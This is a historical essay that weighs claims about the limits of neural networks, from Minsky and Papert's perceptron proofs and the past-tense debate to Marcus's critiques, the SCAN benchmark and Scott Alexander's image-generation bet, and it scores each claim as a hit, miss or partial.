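*Connectedness*, the question of whether a drawing is all in one piece, also requires an order that grows without limit as the picture gets larger. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to take input from many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert also gave a simpler proof for perceptrons in which each association unit takes input only from a small disc. The proof uses a drawing in two pieces, so long that no disc covers both ends. The drawing is designed so that changing either end alone joins the pieces, while changing both leaves two pieces again. The original drawing must give a total below the threshold,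 and each change alone must raise the total to the threshold or above. Since no unit takes input from both ends, making both changes adds both increases, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the drawing as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the two ends as the two inputs.

Block replied that people can't see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* had two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. This was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker defence of it as a route to machines that can do whatever people can. People can count the dots if they have to, and Minsky and Papert showed that an ordinary computer can solve both problems with very little memory.

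The theorems still hold, and no future network can refute them, so they are hits.

### The conjecture about more layers

The theorems did not apply to networks with several adjustable layers. Researchers already knew that networks with hidden units could solve problems such as exclusive-or, but they had no good procedure for training those units. When the output is wrong, the perceptron rule can correct the last layer, but it doesn't identify which hidden units caused the error.

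Minsky and Papert discussed multilayer networks only briefly. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to more layers. They called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. Olazaran compares this wording to an insurance policy. Though hedged, calling the extension "sterile" was still a prediction about what research would find.

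Some evidence supported the judgement. Several groups had tried to train multilayer networks in the early 1960s, and none had found a satisfactory method. Block replied that the capabilities of more complex perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored", which was true, but he had no result to cite yet.

The method that changed this was *back-propagation*, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986. Others had worked out versions of it earlier. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Calculus then gives each unit's share of the blame. For an output unit with output *o* and correct answer *t*, the error signal is

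δ_output = (t − o) · o · (1 − o)

For a hidden unit with output *h*, the program adds up the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight:

δ_hidden = h · (1 − h) · Σ w · δ_output

The program then changes each weight by the product of a small constant, the error signal of the unit the weight leads to, and the activity of the unit it comes from. Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when the right answer is 0. Its error signal is −0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.128. A hidden unit with output 0.5 and a connection weight of 2 to that unit gets an error signal of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × (−0.128) = −0.064. If the constant is 0.5, the weight from an input of 1 to the hidden unit falls by 0.032. The program repeats this for every weight and every example, and it can pass error signals back through any number of layers.

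Back-propagation trained small networks to compute exclusive-or and parity. This did not contradict the theorems, because these networks had more than one adjustable layer. Their hidden units also typically received all the inputs, an arrangement Minsky and Papert had ruled out as uninteresting. Deeper networks better address their concern about locality. A network can compute the parity of 400 inputs by taking the exclusive-or of pairs, then of pairs of the results, and so on, using 399 small exclusive-or networks in nine stages. No unit needs more than three incoming connections. However, a network that can compute a function may still be hard to train from examples, and parity over many inputs remains difficult for back-propagation to learn.

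Minsky and Papert were partly right about what would not carry over from perceptrons to multilayer networks. Back-propagation has no general guarantee like the perceptron convergence theorem, and it can settle on weights that are not the best available. But their judgement that research on multilayer networks would be sterile counts as a miss. Back-propagation seriously weakened it in 1986, and the useful networks of the following decades refuted it.

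By 1988, when they published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert accepted that the new networks could learn small problems, but they now doubted that these successes would carry over to large ones. Training times, or the range of sizes that the weights needed to have, might grow too quickly. This concern was reasonable, since the field had mostly small demonstrations to show, but the forecast was wrong. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was already a large network trained by back-propagation, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Minsky and Papert had identified a real obstacle, though, since networks on this scale needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1988.

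### Whether the book ended the research

According to a popular story, *Perceptrons* cut off funding for neural networks and held the field back until the 1980s. If this is true, the years without a refutation are weaker evidence for the conjecture, because fewer researchers would have been trying to refute it.

The timing suggests that the book alone did not drive researchers away from neural networks. According to Olazaran, two of the three main American groups had already left the field when it appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved to signal processing, where its methods were working well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute lost funding for its network machine in 1966, hired one of Minsky's students to teach it the programming language LISP, and went on to build Shakey, a robot that used symbolic planning. Both groups had struggled to train networks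 with several layers.

Rosenblatt's group carried on, but it was short of money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before the book came out. The office's grants were around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, and a rule in the 1970 defence budget required research to have direct military relevance. At a tribute after Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971, the head of his division at Cornell blamed that rule for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants.

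*Perceptrons* still had an effect. Many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they could have influenced people before the book was published. Minsky said in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those". He thought he and Papert had been too thorough and had left nothing for students to do. In 1988 Papert gave a different explanation, saying that other AI researchers had treated their work as proof that all neural networks were bad, although more than half of the book was about things perceptrons could do. By then neural networks were popular again, which gave Minsky and Papert a reason to distance themselves from that interpretation.

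Olazaran calls the book the "last push" in a decline that was already under way. His sociological perspective leads him to look for institutional causes, and he may underrate how much the failure to train hidden units mattered. But his interviews and dates are good evidence that the decline had more than one cause. In a later article, he argues that the official view that the whole neural-network approach had to be abandoned came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution.

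The years from 1969 to 1986 add little support to the conjecture, because few people were working on the problem. The failures before 1969 are better evidence for it. Newell and Simon made a related mistake in 1976, when they counted the absence of specific rival hypotheses as evidence for their own symbolic hypothesis. Rival approaches had lost much of their funding by then.

### The symbolic school's forecasts for its own method

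Simon presented his and Newell's best-known forecasts, which covered the next ten years, at a meeting of operations researchers in November 1957. The deadline was therefore late 1967, though some lists give 1968 because the speech was printed in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces much of the speech. The forecast about chess came true 30 years late. Simon and Newell made three other forecasts for the same ten years.

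They expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. None had done so by 1967, so the forecast was wrong. An early clear case of a computer proving something mathematicians had failed to prove came in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s. Even then, people had supplied the statement to prove.

They also expected a computer to write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. This forecast can't be scored, because it is unclear how many critics would have to agree or what "considerable" means. In the same speech, Simon mentioned that a competent judge had already found the ILLIAC computer's music aesthetically interesting, so a lenient reader could have called the forecast true almost at once.

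The fourth forecast, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in full, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Conversable Economist's version stops at "qualitative statements", which makes the forecast nearly impossible to get wrong, since most psychological theories were already qualitative statements. By 1967 some psychologists did describe thinking as information processing, but it is hard to argue that most theories across psychology took the form described in the full version. The forecast was a miss, although its direction was right for the study of cognition.

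Simon disagreed. When the philosopher William Rapaport asked him for a reference in 1998, Simon replied that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. He added that some people never seem to learn. He didn't explain in the exchange why he considered them successful (Rapaport and Simon 1998). If he meant that computers were moving in the directions he had named, he had a point, but the predictions were meant to come true within ten years.

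The forecasts of the 1960s were broader. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. He was plainly wrong, since by 1985 expert systems could advise on a few narrow subjects and robots could do a limited range of factory jobs. Minsky's 1967 forecast, that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation, is a little vaguer. But it was also wrong even if a generation is generously taken to be 30 years, because in 1997 computers could beat the world chess champion but could not hold an ordinary conversation.

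People usually also attribute a much more sweeping prediction to Minsky. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years, and that it would soon start educating itself at fantastic speed. Minsky denied the quotation, and the Stanford researchers whose robot was the subject of the article also criticised it heavily. The prediction would have been wrong by 1978, but given the dispute it shouldn't count against Minsky, whose record from 1967 is poor even without it.

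The most determined test of the symbolic approach was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team began writing down everyday knowledge that people rarely bother to state, such as that people stay dead once they have died, in a logical language. Lenat expected that after about ten years of work by hand, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading, with people mainly answering its questions. This had not happened by the mid-1990s. Lenat's company found customers for Cyc, but its staff were still adding knowledge by hand decades later, and the collection grew to tens of millions of entries. Unlike the conjecture about multilayer networks, Lenat's forecast failed after people had spent decades trying to make it come true.

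Simon warned his audience in 1957 that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he was describing. He could point to a theorem prover, a fair checkers player and a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A. Rosenblatt had a program that could tell left from right. Despite their opposite views about architecture, both wrongly took early success on small tasks as a sign that success on much harder ones was close.

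The table makes the symbolic school look worse partly because its members gave dates for their predictions. Rosenblatt would probably have done badly too if he had said when a perceptron would translate speech. The table lists Minsky's forecasts with the symbolic school's, although he had built networks himself, because by the 1960s both sides treated him as the leading critic of perceptrons.

| Claim | Date | Kind | Outcome | Verdict |
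|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Connectionist** | | | | |
| Rosenblatt: the learning rule finds a solution if one exists | Late 1950s | Mathematical conjecture | Proved | Hit |
| Navy: perceptrons will walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be conscious | 1958 | Undated "will" | Later networks did the first four | Partial |
| Rosenblatt, in the press: they will recognise people and read handwriting | 1958 | Undated "will" | Multilayer networks did both by 2014 | Hit, on the broad meaning of "perceptron" |
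| Rosenblatt, in the press: speech translation is one difficult step away | 1958 | Undated "will" | Arrived in the 2010s, after many steps | Partial |
| **Symbolic** | | | | |
| Simon and Newell: computer chess champion within ten years | 1957 | Timed | 1997 | Miss |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem within ten years | 1957 | Timed | Not by 1967 | Miss |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value within ten years | 1957 | Timed | No clear threshold | Unscorable |
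| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories about programs within ten years | 1957 | Timed | True of part of the field at most | Miss |
| Simon: machines can do any human work within twenty years | 1965 | Timed | Not by 1985 | Miss |
| Minsky: AI substantially solved within a generation | 1967 | Timed, loosely | Not by 1997 | Miss |
| Minsky and Papert: one adjustable layer cannot compute parity or connectedness from local views | 1969 | Limit claim, with proof | Still holds | Hit |
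| Minsky and Papert: extending perceptrons to more layers is sterile | 1969 | Conjecture | Refuted by later multilayer networks | Miss |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*: human-level machine in three to eight years | 1970 | Timed, disputed | Not by 1978 | Not counted |
| Lenat: Cyc will learn mainly by reading after about ten years | 1980s | Timed | Work by hand continued | Miss |
| Minsky and Papert: multilayer networks will not scale to large problems | 1988 | Undated doubt | Refuted by large networks from 2012 | Miss |

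## Whether networks can learn rules and combine known parts

After back-propagation made multilayer networks trainable, critics questioned what these networks could learn from examples. They doubted that a network could learn a rule that holds for every case, such as the rule for regular past tenses, or manage *compositional generalisation*, which means handling new combinations of parts it has encountered separately. Critics attached no date to most of these claims, but researchers have tried to refute them for almost forty years, so they are among the best-tested claims about the limits of AI.

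### The past-tense debate

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded from their past-tense network that children don't have to work out the rules of the past tense, or even that there are any. Pinker, a psychologist, and Prince, a linguist, published a long reply in 1988, *On Language and Connectionism*, which judged the network more strictly than its builders had. They counted a verb as a failure if the network's strong responses included a wrong form, even alongside the right one, or if it had no strong response. By this standard, the network failed on 24 of the 72 new regular verbs. It had no strong response for six ordinary verbs, including "jump" and "soak", and it produced "typeded" for "type" and "toureder" for "tour".

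They blamed many of these errors on the network's lack of a variable for the verb stem, without which it could only associate endings with the particular sounds in its training verbs. The input format was also a problem because it reduced each word to an unordered set of three-sound patterns. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same three-sound patterns, so the network could not have told them apart. It also had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, because they sound the same.

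Pinker and Prince also tested the network as a model of how children learn verbs. Both children and the network produce forms like "ated", which the network makes by blending "ate" and "eated". Pinker and Prince suggested that children instead mistake "ate" for a base verb and add the regular ending to it. If so, children should also say things like "wenting", and they do. They should also stop saying "ated" when an adult supplies the correct base verb. In an experiment by Stan Kuczaj, such errors almost vanished when children heard the base verb first. The network produced blends even though it always received the correct base verb. This is good evidence against the 1986 network as a model of children, but it doesn't show what other networks can learn.

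Rumelhart and McClelland predicted that people would occasionally double the regular past-tense ending, as in "dripted", and would do so more often when the stem ends in a p or k sound. Pinker and Prince searched transcripts of children's speech and found seven verbs with doubled endings, among them "ropeded", "likeded" and "tieded". They judged that the prediction had failed because the errors were not confined to regular verbs ending in those sounds. But the prediction said only "more frequently", and five of the seven verbs do end in p or k, so it counts as correct, though on very few examples.

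Pinker and Prince predicted that networks like the 1986 one would have similar problems wherever researchers used them to model higher-level thought. They thought it unlikely that any model could do without distinctions such as the one between a stem and its ending, but they allowed that a better network might overcome many of the flaws. According to Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, the critique persuaded many linguists of a broader claim, that neural networks were not a viable way to model language at all.

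Kirov and Cotterell gave the task to a newer kind of network, in which an encoder reads the sounds of the verb in order and a decoder produces the past tense one sound at a time. This design can represent words of any length without losing the order of their sounds. They trained it on about 80 per cent of a list of 4,039 verbs and held back the rest for tuning and testing.

| Verbs | Neural network | Rule-learning program |
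|---|---|---|
| Regular, in training | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Regular, new | 98.9% | 100% |
| Irregular, in training | 97.6% | 0% |
| Irregular, new | 28.6% | 0% |

The rule-learning program, which looks for sound changes that many verbs share, was perfect on new regular verbs. But it never preferred an irregular form, even for verbs in its training set. The network did well on both regular and irregular verbs. It scored low on new irregular verbs, as we should expect of a good learner, since nobody could know that the past tense of "throw" is "threw" without having heard it. All its errors on irregular verbs were regular forms such as "throwed", and it produced no blends like "ated". It made a few odd errors on regular verbs, such as "thun" as the past tense of "thin".

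This refutes the broad claim that a network without built-in rules cannot learn the regular past tense. Someone could reply that the new network succeeded because it implements rules. Pinker and Prince had said in advance that an improved network would not vindicate their opponents if linguistic theory dictated its main structure. But this network's design came from machine translation, and Kirov and Cotterell gave it no information about which sounds resemble each other. They could not tell whether the network had developed separate routes for regular and irregular verbs during training.

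Whether people learn the past tense in the same way is a separate question. The network's probabilities for invented verbs matched people's choices somewhat better than the rule program's did. For regular forms, the correlation was 0.48 for the network and 0.35 for the rule program. But when Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater retrained the network from different random starting weights in *Are We There Yet?* (2019), the match varied considerably. Any network that receives only sounds also still can't tell "ring" from "wring", whereas a language model can use the rest of the sentence to do so.

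### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their argument has five premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind must explain why the two abilities go together.
3. A symbol system explains it. If the thought is made of the parts JOHN, LOVES and MARY, the machinery that puts them together in one order can also put them together in the other.
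4. Networks as such do not explain it. An engineer could give a network a unit for "John loves Mary" and no unit for "Mary loves John".
5. An engineer could also build a network that has parts and rules for combining them, but this would be a symbol system that happens to run on network hardware.

They concluded that connectionism is either wrong about the mind or, at best, a theory of how the brain implements a symbol system.

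The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write a grammar in which "John" can only be a subject and "Mary" only an object. To rule this out, Fodor and Pylyshyn need an extra assumption about which grammars minds have. Connectionists could then add an assumption about how networks are trained. His objection seems right, and it means the symbolic explanation has a much smaller advantage than the premises suggest.

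David Chalmers disputed the claim that a network could process sentence structure only by implementing a symbol system. In 1990 he trained one network to store sentences as patterns spread across its units, and another to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive. The second network did this in one step, without first extracting the words, and it also worked on sentences he had held back from its training. The sentences were short and had a fixed form, so the experiment showed that such processing was possible, but not how well it would extend to longer or more varied sentences.

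The prediction that networks cannot learn to be systematic was wrong. Current language models can read an unfamiliar story in which Mary loves John, keep track of who loves whom, and answer correctly when the names are swapped. This error should not be counted against Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they accepted that a network could be set up to handle both "Mary loves John" and "John loves Mary". The separate claim that networks do not guarantee systematicity is about explanation, so no benchmark result could refute it.

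There is also evidence that systematicity does not come automatically. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models can usually reverse such a fact when it appears in the prompt, so the difficulty is in recalling facts from training. People also find some things much harder to recall in one direction than the other, but a database with an explicit PARENT-OF relation would not have this problem.

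### The identity function

Gary Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, looked for the simplest rule that a standard network would fail to extend. In work published in 1998 and in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he used the identity function, whose output always equals its input. People who are shown that 0010 goes with 0010, 0100 with 0100 and 1010 with 1010 usually answer 0111 when asked what goes with 0111.

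We can train a network with four input units and four output units, one for each binary digit, using only even numbers. In binary, even numbers end in 0, so the last input unit is never on and the last output unit should never come on. We use the learning rule from the past-tense network but leave out the element of chance, so a unit comes on whenever its sum exceeds its threshold. All weights and thresholds start at zero.

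We start with the output unit for the third digit, which makes four errors when we present the numbers from 0010 to 1110 in order. After we correct it for each error, its weights from the four inputs are −1, 0, 2 and 0, its threshold is 0, and it is right on every even number. For example, 1110 gives −1 + 0 + 2 = 1, which exceeds the threshold, so the unit correctly comes on.

Staying off is always correct for the last output unit during training, so it makes no errors and its weights never change. The rule also changes only the weights from active inputs, and the last input is never active, so all the weights leading from it stay at zero. The trained network therefore outputs 0110 for both 0110 and 0111. More training on even numbers would not change this. Hidden units and back-propagation do not normally help either, because every example still pushes the last output unit towards staying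 off.

Marcus was right about this kind of network, and the reasoning is close to a proof. But the training examples fit two rules equally well: "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". The network's answer is correct under the second rule. People prefer the first because they assume that all four digits work the same way. An engineer can build the same assumption into a network by using one set of weights for every position. What the network learns about copying the first three digits then also applies to the fourth.

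Marcus might describe shared weights as an operation over a variable, since the same operation applies to whatever digit is in each position. In that case the success of such networks would not refute him, because his claim exempted networks with machinery for such operations, and his 2001 book set out to show that neuron-like units could provide it. But shared weights were not a concession to symbolic AI, since LeCun's image networks already used them in the 1980s to recognise a shape wherever it appeared. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use the same weights at every position in a text.

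Training can also produce variable-like mechanisms that nobody designed. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found parts of language models that search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. These parts work even on random sequences, so they don't depend on the model having seen the words in that order before. This is a problem for the view that engineers must build variables in, though it fits the view that intelligence needs something like them.

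A narrower version of Marcus's point still holds for language models. They divide text into chunks called tokens and learn a separate set of numbers for each one. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some GPT-3 models could not repeat certain strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", when asked to. Each of these strings was a single token that had probably almost never appeared in training. The models could copy almost any other text but failed on these strings, much as the small network failed on the last digit.

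### SCAN and its successors

In 2018 Marcus wrote in Nautilus that his 1998 experiments still held, and cited work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni as support. Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network translates simple commands into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK. What the test measures depends on which of the roughly 20,000 possible commands the network sees during training.

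| What was new in the test | Best accuracy in 2018 |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in longer commands | 90% |
| "Jump" in longer commands | 1% |
| Action sequences longer than any in training | 21% |

In the "jump" test, the training data included the command "jump" many times, but only by itself. It included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of longer command. A person with the same training would know how to "jump twice", but the networks almost always failed. "Turn left" was much easier because the action LTURN is also part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained on it in combination with other actions.

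This was an accurate report of what networks failed to do at the time, but the limit did not last long. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3 trained on code. They gave it 14 worked examples of breaking a command into parts and handling each part in turn. It solved more than 99 per cent of the test with longer action sequences, compared with 16 per cent when given examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The model wrote its answers in a shorthand that a small script expanded, so it did not have to write out the longest sequences itself. It had also learned from a vast amount of text and code, while the 2018 networks were trained from scratch.

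Lake and Baroni themselves then showed that a small network could succeed if it was trained on tasks that required combining known parts. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer on many small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own invented words and meanings, so memorising them didn't help. To do well, the network had to work out what the words meant from a few examples and combine them.

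They compared it with 25 people on instructions such as "dax fep", where one word might stand for a coloured circle and another for repeating it three times. People gave the answer the rules implied 81 per cent of the time and the network 82 per cent, and the network made some of the same kinds of error. With similar training, the network got more than 99 per cent right on SCAN's "jump" test. But it failed completely on the test with longer action sequences and on some new sentence structures in another benchmark.

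The claim that networks cannot combine known parts in new ways is therefore wrong. Lake and Baroni's results suggest the weaker claim that a standard network trained only to fit its examples will not reliably learn to do this, and that practice at combining some things may not carry over to longer or differently structured combinations.

### Long multiplication

Marcus (2023) applied the same argument to language models in *Math is hard*, published that October. He discussed MathGLM, a network with two billion weights that its developers had trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. It got 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with GPT-4's 7 per cent, but did worse as the numbers got longer. Marcus concluded that such models generalise by similarity to their training examples and never learn an algorithm for multiplying. He argued that no amount of data would give them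 true understanding, although a hybrid with other methods might work. He linked this to the arguments he and Pinker had made about the past tense thirty years earlier.

Falling accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes *n*² single-digit multiplications, plus additions. If each multiplication is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, all of them are right with probability

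*p*^(*n*²)

If a model multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in *n*² steps, and gets each step right with independent probability 0.999, its answer will be right 98 per cent of the time for five-digit numbers but only 67 per cent of the time for twenty-digit numbers. A person who knows the method also makes more mistakes on longer problems. To show that a model lacks the algorithm, we need to look at how it gets its answers or which problems it gets wrong.

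Several groups have since trained networks to multiply without a calculator or code. Shen and colleagues, in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), changed how the numbers were presented and got near-perfect results on numbers of up to 12 digits with only 300,000 training examples. Deng and colleagues, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), trained a small model to write out its working, then gradually removed the written steps. The model reached 99 per cent accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit problems. Deng also tested commercial models that write out their reasoning. In February 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini did well up to about 13 digits by 13, while in earlier tests GPT-4o had struggled beyond four by four.

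In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on problems and answers, their transformer got less than 1 per cent of the problems right, and a bigger one did no better. A small transformer trained with Deng's method got all of them right. The researchers found that this network computed products of pairs of digits, stored them, and retrieved them to compute later digits of the answer.

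Marcus was partly right: more examples of the same kind don't solve the problem, but Bai and colleagues found a network that did arrive at an algorithm, which he had said never happens. "True understanding" can't be scored without a test for it. The strongest claim that still holds is that none of these results shows a network as reliable as a calculator on numbers of any length.

### A bet about pictures

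In 2022 the argument about combining known parts extended to image generators. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to draw the right objects and colours in the wrong arrangement. Scott Alexander wrote that he expected a few months of research to solve such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that they arose because the system lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might require solving all of AI.

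They bet $100, on terms that Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* sets out in full. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts:

- a stained-glass library scene in which a raven sits on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
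- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Alexander declared victory in September 2022 because he thought Google's Imagen had succeeded with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. His readers disagreed with his verdict. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of them to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but only five accepted the best llama picture, because the bell looked more like a globe. None of the ten thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

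In January 2024 Surge AI tested newer models. DALL-E 3 met the terms for two prompts and Midjourney for none. Prediction markets, which had given a 62 per cent chance that Surge would declare Alexander the winner for 2023, were too optimistic. By December 2024 Alexander thought that Google's Imagen 3 had succeeded with three of the five prompts, and a LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, also described its pictures as fairly convincing. On the agreed date, GPT-4o succeeded with all five. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that Gwern confirmed the result.

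Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of "a few months" was wrong, since success took two and a half to three years. His premature claim also shows why a bet needs an independent judge. Although he had set the terms himself, he read the pictures more generously than people with no stake in the result.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his bet but disputed his post's implication that AI had mastered compositionality. The bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt that GPT-4o failed, which combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline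 and a raven with a key.

Training on the public prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus found that GPT-4o also succeeded with a new prompt of similar difficulty, a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball. Success also depends on the number of details in the prompt. Suppose a model gets each detail right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then gets every detail right in 33 per cent of attempts at a five-detail scene, and has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. For a scene with twelve details, each attempt succeeds only 7 per cent of the time, so four failures in a row are likely. The same model could therefore meet the terms of Alexander's bet and fail Marcus's test. Marcus is right that this isn't mastery, but the failures he found don't show that the model can't combine parts.

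Marcus also mentioned ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring rules from a few coloured grids and sometimes combining them. As he understood it in July 2025, models still did poorly on the test, and the best ones then solved less than a fifth of the puzzles. The average person who took it solved about 60 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved more than half in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved about 85 per cent in February 2026, so the low scores of July 2025 were not a sign of a lasting limit.

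Marcus ended with a new prediction that people will still easily find clear failures of compositionality at the end of 2027 because of built-in limits of language models. He had found half a dozen failures that a teenager would notice in less than an hour, which gives a usable threshold for scoring the prediction. His explanation would need separate evidence, since errors could persist for other reasons.

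| Claim | Verdict | Narrower version that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Rumelhart and McClelland (1986): people will double past-tense endings, more often after p or k | Hit, on seven verbs | The claim as stated |
| Pinker and Prince (1988), read broadly: networks cannot learn the regular past tense without built-in rules | Miss | A network that receives only sounds cannot separate "ring" from "wring" |
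| Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988): networks do not guarantee systematicity | Unscorable; a miss if read as "cannot learn" | Systematicity depends on design and training |
| Marcus (1998): a standard network will not extend the identity function to an untrained digit | Hit | The claim as stated, for networks without shared weights |
| Marcus (2018), citing SCAN: the limits found in 1998 still hold for newer networks | Miss, as a lasting limit | Fitting examples does not reliably teach a network to combine parts |
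| Marcus (2023): more data will not teach language models to multiply | Partial | More examples alone are not enough, and reliability at any length is unproven |
| Alexander (2022): a few months of research will fix image composition | Miss, by more than two years | Ordinary progress fixed the five chosen prompts |
| Alexander (2022): three of five prompts by June 2025 | Hit | The claim as stated |
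| Vitor (2022): no model will manage three of five by June 2025 | Miss | Scenes with many details still defeated GPT-4o in 2025 |
| Marcus (2025): clear failures will be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Open | Not yet due |

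## Common sense, reasoning and reliability in language models

By the late 2010s, in addition to their complaints about grammar and word order, the critics doubted that networks would acquire common sense, reason about unfamiliar situations or become reliable enough to trust. Marcus (2018) published the fullest list, with ten concerns, in *Deep Learning* that January, five months before OpenAI released its first GPT model.

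| Concern in 2018 | Kind of statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Report | True of training, but a trained model can use a new word after one definition |
| Shallow, with little transfer | Report | Much less true |
| No natural way to handle hierarchy | Report | Language models cope well with clauses inside clauses |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Report | No longer true of ordinary texts |
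| Opaque | Report | Still largely true |
| Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Report, plus a limit claim about common sense | The limit claim was wrong |
| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Report | No agreed test of "inherently" |
| Presumes a stable world | General claim, plus a loose forecast about stock prediction | Too vague to score |
| Answers often cannot be fully trusted | Report | Still true |
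| Hard to engineer with | Report | Guarantees are still missing |

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so Marcus was mostly describing the networks of 2017. Those descriptions were accurate, but they are not evidence for or against his skill as a forecaster.

Marcus wrote that problems of common sense "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for". His examples included whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Current language models answer such questions easily, so this forecast was wrong.

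Marcus also discussed a proposal from Hinton and LeCun to train networks without human labels, for instance by having them predict the next frame of a video. He thought this useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Developers train language models in much the same way, by having them predict the next piece of text. The models became good at open-ended inference, but they are still hard to interpret and debug, so he was right about two of the three.

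His main conclusion was that deep learning needs other techniques to reach general intelligence. That claim is conditional and remains unresolved. The remark that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" is too hedged to score.

Unlike many critics, Marcus proposed tests, including eighth-grade science questions that require inference. In 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that relied heavily on language models, correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam.

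### The wall and the loss curves

Four years later, Marcus dropped the hedge from his claim about a wall and titled a 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In it, he wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models get better at predicting text in a regular way as they grow and train on more data. Marcus replied that predicting words is not comprehension, and that the regularity might not hold forever. He compared it with Moore's law for computer chips, which had arguably begun to slow after decades. He also cited studies of models larger than GPT-3 in which extra size did little to improve truthfulness, reasoning or common sense.

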